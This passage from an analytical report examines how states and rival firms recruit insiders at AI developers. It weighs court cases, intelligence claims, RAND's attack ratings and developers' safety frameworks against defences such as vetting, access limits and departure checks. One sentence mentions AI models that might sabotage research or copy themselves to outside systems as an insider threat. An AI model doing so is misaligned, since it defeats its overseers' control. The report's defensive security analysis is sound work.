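| Denied bail | 1.6% | 8.2% |
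| Sent to prison if convicted | About half | 80% |
| Average sentence | 12 months | 27 months |

The share in the first row rose to one in three for defendants with Asian names whom Kim took to be American citizens. People of Chinese descent were 16 per cent of those charged under the Act before 2009 and have been the majority since.

Kim acknowledges that the study could not control for the seriousness of the crimes, so longer sentences might reflect more valuable secrets. Some defendants may have been denied bail because they were likely to flee, although only one of the 249 released on bail did. The first row is harder to explain by seriousness. It suggests that prosecutors were charging people with Chinese names on weaker evidence. It could also mean that evidence and witnesses in China were harder to obtain, which would make even sound cases more likely to fail.

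In February 2022, Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said he believed the department's actions had been "driven by genuine national security concerns". He did not accept that it had applied a lower standard to people with Chinese ties, but he conceded that grouping the cases under one name had helped create that "harmful perception". His division would supervise academic cases more closely and weigh the evidence of intent and the connection to national or economic security. He also said that the Chinese government stood apart from other threats and that prosecutions would continue.

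Olsen also warned that lost trust could damage security by alienating the communities that the Chinese government targets. At an AI developer, an engineer who receives a suspicious offer from abroad is often the only person who can report it, but has good reason not to if they expect to become the suspect.

The counts give little support to screening staff by origin. CSIS considers nationality, but not ethnicity, a predictor of espionage, and says that Americans of Chinese descent are very unlikely to be recruited. The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, identified 1,485 people who had spied on the US government or private organisations on American soil between 1990 and 2019. In a later analysis, it counted 276 people who had spied for China, 24 per cent of whom were born in America. It put the yearly chance that a person born in China would be an identified spy at about 1 in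 404,000.

At that rate, a company with 500 employees born in China would expect one identified spy in about 800 years. The true rate at an AI developer may be higher, because its engineers have far more to steal than the average resident and many spies go unidentified. But even at a hundred times that rate, the company would expect one case in eight years, and in any one year it would be wrong about almost everyone it suspected.

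### What the agencies say

Intelligence and police agencies describe a much larger problem than court records show. In January 2022, FBI director Christopher Wray said the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations focused on Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology, and was opening a new one about every 12 hours. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) was still citing those figures. A case every 12 hours is about 730 a year, roughly 45 times the 16 or so people prosecutors charged each year under the Economic Espionage Act between 2017 and 2019.

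The comparison exaggerates the gap because Wray's new cases concerned Chinese intelligence operations in general, which can include hacking, political influence and harassment of dissidents. An investigation can also be useful without leading to a prosecution, for example if the FBI warns a company in time. Wray's figures are good evidence of how the FBI spends its effort, but they do not show how many insiders a state has recruited or whether any of them worked on AI.

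MI5 gave a more specific warning on 30 September 2026, when it named the China General Technology Research Institute as a front for China's Ministry of State Security. AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026) reports that more than 100 academics in Britain had contributed to projects funded by the institute. The subjects included AI, cybersecurity and ways of hiding data in pictures. According to China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026), MI5 said the institute's main purpose was to improve the ministry's technical capability for espionage, and that many of those involved had acted in good faith.

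No court has tested MI5's account, but if it is right, a state service has been paying AI specialists through a respectable-looking body, much as Yanjun Xu paid engineers for lectures. This is more direct evidence of a state's interest in AI expertise than anything prosecutors proved about Ding. The hundred academics do not belong in a count of recruited insiders, though, because they did research for a sponsor, many without knowing who it was, and none is accused of taking an AI developer's secrets.

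Press summaries tend to blur such distinctions. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026), published in November, cites a European agency's estimate that China has about 600,000 intelligence and security personnel. That figure includes the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, so it can't be used to estimate how many people recruit abroad. The article also presents Ding's arrest as part of a national campaign without mentioning that a judge had acquitted him in August of economic espionage, the charge that made his case relevant to that claim.

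Broader accounts have a similar difficulty. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a think-tank report, describes hacking, insider theft and research collaboration as parts of an "elaborate espionage ecosystem" run by Beijing. Courts have confirmed examples of hacking and insider theft but have seldom had to decide whether Beijing coordinated them.

### What classified knowledge could add

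Agencies surely have information that would change what the public knows about these cases. Intercepted messages could show that an official had asked for a theft that appeared in court to be the thief's own idea. A defector could identify a source whom no company had suspected. Herbig notes that prosecutors often accept pleas to lesser charges to keep classified information out of open court, so a conviction for mishandling documents can conceal a much more serious case. Agencies may also know of insiders whom they chose to watch, or whom an employer quietly moved to other work.

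But classified files cannot provide a complete count. Herbig distinguishes cases that have not been made public from those that nobody has uncovered, and classified files can add only the first group. An agency also cannot work out how often recruitment succeeds unless it knows how many people were approached and did not report it.

Agencies can also disagree about what their own information means. The Korea Daily cites a CNN report that American agencies were divided over whether a woman linked to Jensen Huang was a Chinese intelligence officer or a private citizen whom the state had used. Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026 and returned later that month. PBS News reported in December that he disputes that she was a Chinese asset at all. If the agencies cannot settle such a prominent case, their private totals must also include many judgement calls.

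Outsiders cannot test a classified assessment the way Ding's lawyers could cross-examine the witnesses against him. An agency may know of an official who directed Ding and may have preferred to lose the espionage counts rather than expose its source. But someone could say the same of any case in which prosecutors failed to prove a state's involvement, and no one without access to the files could disprove it.

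## How security assessments rate insider recruitment, tested against the cases

Security specialists have tried to estimate how often an attempt to recruit an insider would succeed, including attempts that would never reach a court. The estimate AI developers cite most is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024).

### RAND's ratings

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

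| Class | People and time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited skill, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months; or an insider | $1 million | Crime groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 people, a year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
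| 5 | 1,000 people, years | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND puts an insider acting alone in the third class, even one with no budget, because it thought that stopping insiders takes about as much investment as stopping organised crime.

The report describes 38 ways to attack, five of which it classes as human intelligence. RAND scored each from 1 to 5 for its chance of success, in steps of 20 percentage points, so a 1 means up to 20 per cent and a 5 means more than 80 per cent.

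| Route | Classes 1 and 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Pressure on the company, for example through an investment | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access approved by the company's own leaders | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

These chances look high partly because of how RAND defined them. RAND assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic security, and counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if many obstacles remained. It scored each class of attacker by its most capable member. So the 5 for bribery does not mean that a leading intelligence service has an 80 per cent chance of stealing a well-guarded model.

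The scores are based on interviews with 32 experts, only two of whom specialised in insider threats. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND settled on a rough centre of opinion instead of calculating an average. The experts' views on human intelligence varied widely, but they broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

The past cases RAND cites come mostly from government. Its examples of bribes and cooperation include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside American intelligence because she opposed US policy in Central America; Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who said he did it for money; and two US Navy sailors arrested in 2023. Its examples of placement include Kim Philby, the Soviet agent in British intelligence, and Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer at Motorola. Jin is the only company employee among them, and she is a poor example of placement because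 the judge who convicted her of stealing trade secrets in 2012 acquitted her of economic espionage.

The examples show that states recruit and place people in other governments, but they provide much less evidence about companies. RAND would reply that public cases are a biased sample. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

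### What later assessments changed

No later assessment seems to have rescored bribery or placement as routes to model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) applied RAND's approach to algorithmic secrets. It kept the five classes of attacker and added routes, including former employees and elicitation (drawing secrets out of someone in a seemingly innocent conversation). The experts consulted for the paper rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class, including amateurs.

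That is a big change from the 1 that amateurs got for bribery in 2024, but it doesn't show that recruitment has become easier. The target is now algorithmic secrets, which an employee can give away by talking. The threats also include careless conversations at conferences, which involve no recruitment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked participants whether each attack was feasible, yes or no, then converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score can therefore mean that most participants thought an attack was possible, even if they didn't expect it to usually work. Twenty people took part, three of them with expertise in human intelligence attacks.

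The cases support a higher rating for weak attackers, at least for theft of documents. Uka Uche of Trelleborg gave test data to a friend as a favour. No report mentions a payment to the TSMC engineers who logged in for a former colleague. Even Yanjun Xu, backed by a large intelligence service, needed little money. His $3,500 for David Zheng and the $7,000 he carried to Belgium total $10,500, about the whole budget of RAND's second class of attacker.

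The 2026 study is less convincing when it cites the 2025 indictment of Linwei Ding to illustrate the danger from former employees, because Ding did his copying while he still worked at Google.

Two other documents treat insiders as a serious threat but give no new scores. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out how to resist RAND's top class of attacker, lists insiders as a route of attack. It also counts AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems as a distinct kind of insider, but does not yet include measures specific to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that security varies across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Some developers commit to protecting weights from insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

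### What developers commit to

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which excludes sophisticated insiders from its scope. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's list of the attackers in scope, which includes "internal employees" and "corporate espionage teams". Together, the list and the exclusion mean that the standard covers an ordinary employee who tries to get the weights, but not one with a legitimate way to access them.

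The name ASL-3 makes it easy to confuse Anthropic's standard with RAND's third security level, which is supposed to stop insiders as well as organised criminals. Anthropic's exclusion means that its standard promises less protection against insiders than RAND's. For the most dangerous capabilities, including AI that can do the work of its whole research staff, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly RAND's fourth level, but it doesn't promise to do so alone. That level is meant to stop most standard operations by leading states.

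Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) raised the standard for models with dangerous potential for misuse to a new "Security Level 2+", according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's second level, but not measures against intelligence services.

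The framework also lets Google DeepMind accept a lower level of security if it judges that level adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every leading developer were equally vulnerable to insider recruitment, each could meet such a test by citing the others' security.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and treats the security of model weights as a standard component. Neither OpenAI, which has an insider-risk programme, nor Google DeepMind seems to have published an exclusion as explicit as Anthropic's. Anthropic may simply have been more candid about who could defeat its controls.

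### Recruitment in five steps

An outside party recruiting an insider has to find someone with the right access, contact them, get their agreement, have the material copied, and avoid discovery long enough to use it. The table grades the public evidence that each kind of recruiter can do this at a technology company. "Strong" means a closely comparable case with a conviction, a guilty plea or good trial evidence. "Partial" means an allegation, an old or less similar case, or one that the FBI was steering. "None" means no public case.

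| Step | Rival company | Less capable state | Leading intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a person with the right access | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| Make contact | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Win agreement | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Copy documents or code | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Copy model weights | None | None | None |
| Avoid discovery long enough | Strong | Partial | Partial |

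The evidence on leading intelligence services comes from China, and the evidence on less capable states comes from Saudi Arabia and North Korea, although North Korea's hackers are more capable than that label suggests.

Rival companies are good at finding the right person to recruit because they know the industry. Sinovel's engineers had lived and worked alongside Dejan Karabasevic, and CXMT's recruiter knew which Samsung engineers were in trouble. Xu picked a specialist in the part he wanted. The Saudi adviser had an easier job, since a large share of Twitter's staff could see user data. None of these recruiters had to identify one of a few dozen people with access to a particular set of files, as a thief of model weights might.

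In these cases, a LinkedIn message, an office tour or a job interview was enough to make contact with an insider. AI developers can't do much to prevent such contact unless they stop their staff from talking to outsiders.

**Winning agreement.** Karabasevic signed a contract, and a jury found that Ahmad Abouammo had acted as a Saudi agent. The evidence that a leading intelligence service can win agreement is weaker than one might expect. David Zheng accepted a trip and a fee, but he was working for the FBI by the time Xu pressed him for his computer files. Dongfan Chung of Boeing is a better example of an engineer serving the Chinese state. A judge convicted him in 2009 of economic espionage and acting as a Chinese agent. But he started in the 1970s, when most of what he could take was on paper.

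**Copying the material.** Karabasevic took source code, and a Samsung engineer allegedly copied information into a notebook. The Saudi recruits only looked up personal data. A North Korean worker gained access to a defence contractor's controlled technical data, though no one has pleaded guilty to that theft. There is no publicly known case of a recruiter getting an insider to copy the weights of a frontier model.

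**Avoiding discovery.** How long an insider must avoid discovery depends on what they take. CXMT needed, and had, seven years to turn Samsung's recipe into mass production. Saudi officials could use a critic's phone number within hours. A buyer of algorithmic secrets would probably want an insider to stay in place for months or years. An insider stealing model weights only has to stay hidden until the copy is complete.

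RAND gives higher scores to attackers with more resources, but the public evidence is best for rival companies, probably because they put what they steal into products that the victim can inspect. The strong grades for companies also apply to the stronger classes of attacker, because each of RAND's classes can do everything that the weaker ones can.

The cases therefore fit RAND's view that bribery is feasible from the third class upwards, if the target is documents or code at a company with ordinary security. They cannot confirm a figure such as 60 to 80 per cent, because court files don't record how many people refused. The score of 5 for placement by a leading intelligence service has the least support. North Korea has placed many remote workers, but no court has found that a state placed a researcher at an AI developer.

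A lower chance per attempt would still be worrying if a state can keep trying. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can run more than 100 operations of its fourth class a year. If each attempt to recruit an insider at a well-guarded developer had a 5 per cent chance of success (an invented figure), twenty independent attempts would have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one success. But a clumsy early attempt might alert the developer and spoil the later ones.

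### How easy is it?

Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, thinks companies underestimate how easily a recruiter could win over their staff. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo says a competent recruiter finds out what an employee already believes and offers a way to act on it. Someone who wants AI to be open to everyone might hear from a group that shares that aim. Someone who thinks the company is hiding risks might meet a sympathetic journalist. Even an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast can be told that a leak would reduce the companies' incentive to race. According to Nevo, employers instead imagine a stranger in a dark alley offering an employee millions to betray everything they believe in, and assume that good people would say no.

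The recruiter then asks for something trivial and gradually makes more serious requests. By the time the employee objects, the recruiter can use the earlier favours as blackmail.

The cases give this argument some support. Gregg Bergersen thought his information was going to Taiwan when it was going to China, and David Zheng thought he was giving a lecture. AI developers also employ many people with strong opinions about how the world should handle AI, and a recruiter could appeal to those opinions. But none of the technology cases discussed here involved an appeal to an employee's views about the technology. The recruits wanted money, status or a job, or wanted to please a friend, so Nevo's most distinctive scenario is still untested.

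Nicholas Eftimiades called Google's insider security "horrific", though Google is one of the richest and most experienced companies in the field. If Ding could upload documents for a year without anyone stopping him, a trained person with patient handlers should do at least as well.

Nobody prominent seems to have made the full opposite case, but several people have made parts of it. Judge Chhabria called Ding's theft "feeble" and saw no government ties behind it. Few of the defendants in Kim's study faced the charge that involves a foreign state, and most of the recent American spies in Herbig's data had volunteered. On this evidence, the typical insider decides on their own to steal and does it badly. A sceptic can add that leading states have for several years had strong reasons to want frontier weights, yet no insider is known to have delivered any.

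Nevo reports that a few of the experts RAND consulted believed standard industry practice was enough to stop even the most capable states, while others thought nothing physically possible would stop them. Nevo rejects the first view because past breaches plainly contradict it, and thinks the second goes slightly too far because states have sometimes wanted information badly and failed to get it.

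The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Chhabria was judging one man's intent and Kim was counting charges, so neither was estimating what a good recruiter could achieve. Their evidence is a good reason to doubt that a foreign government is behind every theft. It is less reassuring about the future, because an employee willing to steal without encouragement is the kind of person a recruiter would hope to find.

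Nevo's side has the stronger argument about documents and know-how, because too many companies with modest means have recruited insiders to take them for recruitment to be difficult. It is still unclear whether the same is true of weights. The sceptics are right that there is no known example, but such thefts might not become public, and the physical difficulty of copying terabytes may explain the lack of examples better than staff loyalty does.

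The most useful missing figure is how many people refuse recruitment. Developers could help by publishing how many suspicious approaches their employees report each year. A hundred reports and no known recruits would be mildly reassuring, while no reports would suggest that staff weren't recognising approaches or didn't trust the company enough to mention them.

### Vetting

Background checks before hiring work best against false identities. They would have done little to stop most of the people in these cases, who had real qualifications and did nothing wrong until after they were hired. Abouammo met his recruiter seven months into the job, and Karabasevic became unhappy with his employer after a demotion.

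Checks during employment are more promising. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include reporting of relationships, strict rules on foreign travel and compulsory holidays among the measures needed against their fourth class. Compulsory holidays help because a colleague takes over the work and may notice something odd. A rule requiring employees to declare paid lectures abroad would at least have made David Zheng either tell GE or lie to it. But the employer also has to act on what employees declare. Xiaoqing Zheng told GE about one of his Chinese companies, and GE saw no immediate conflict.

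Colleagues may be a better source of warning than forms. Nevo says there is a lot of evidence that people around a spy usually suspect something, and that much depends on whether they report it. The intern who scanned Ding's badge had an obvious clue but had no reason to think it was important.

### Access limits and the two-person rule

Nevo calls recruitment a numbers game, which is a reason to give fewer people access. Suppose a recruiter can approach everyone with access to the weights, and each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of agreeing. The figure is invented, but it illustrates how the two measures work together.

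| People with access | Chance that at least one agrees | Chance that at least two agree |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 96% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |

Reducing the group from 500 to 50 helps, and requiring two people to act together helps much more once the group is small. On these assumptions, the two-person rule achieves almost nothing with 500 people. The table overstates the rule's benefit because a colleague may approve a request without having been recruited.

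Documents are harder to protect in this way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartments, so that no single insider can learn everything, and add two-person access for the most sensitive secrets only at their fourth level. The experts they consulted disagreed strongly about whether such measures are worth the damage to research, though few disputed that the damage would be large. The Asian chip cases suggest another weakness of compartments, since CXMT hired groups of engineers who could combine what each of them knew after they left.

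### Departure checks

Many of the thefts happened shortly before the employee left, so checking departing employees is an inexpensive way to look for theft. Structured exit procedures appear at the second of RAND's five levels for algorithmic secrets, among measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect to cost little.

The cases suggest how a developer should search its logs and when it should end an employee's access. The developer should do the search itself instead of relying on a signed promise. Google relied on such a promise from Ding. The search should go back at least two years, because Ding's earliest uploads were nineteen months old when Google first questioned him. It should also cover printing, because one departing SK hynix employee used that method. If the job involves sensitive material, access should end when the employee gives notice. AMSC instead left Karabasevic's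 email account open.

None of this erases what a former employee remembers or stops them from asking friends for help, as Sam Ogoe did two years after leaving Trelleborg. Developers should tell the people who stay that a request from an old colleague can be an attempt to recruit them.

### Nationality

The argument for screening by nationality is that recruiters tend to start with people who have ties to the recruiter's country, and that a state can threaten relatives who live under its control. Such people plausibly receive more approaches than their colleagues.

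People who are approached more often are not necessarily likely to agree, and the case counts give little support for suspecting a whole nationality. Screening by nationality would also miss Abouammo, Anthony Levandowski and the Americans who hosted laptops for North Korean workers. A state that knew a developer excluded its citizens could recruit someone else.

American developers would lose far more researchers than they could replace. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with top papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. The figures are four years old, and a first degree is an imperfect guide to where someone was born. Most Chinese researchers who come to the United States also seem to stay. A Carnegie Endowment study in 2025 followed 100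 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were.

US law also generally forbids employers from choosing staff by national origin. A developer can instead ask everyone with sensitive access the same questions about outside work, foreign travel and offers of money. It can give extra help to anyone whose family might come under pressure, and make clear that they will not lose their job for reporting a threat.

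The strictest security would indirectly make nationality a factor in access again. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for staff who handle certain secrets at their fifth security level to have government clearances or pass an equivalent check, and American clearances are normally open only to citizens. A developer that relied on clearances alone would have to take many of its best researchers off its most important work.
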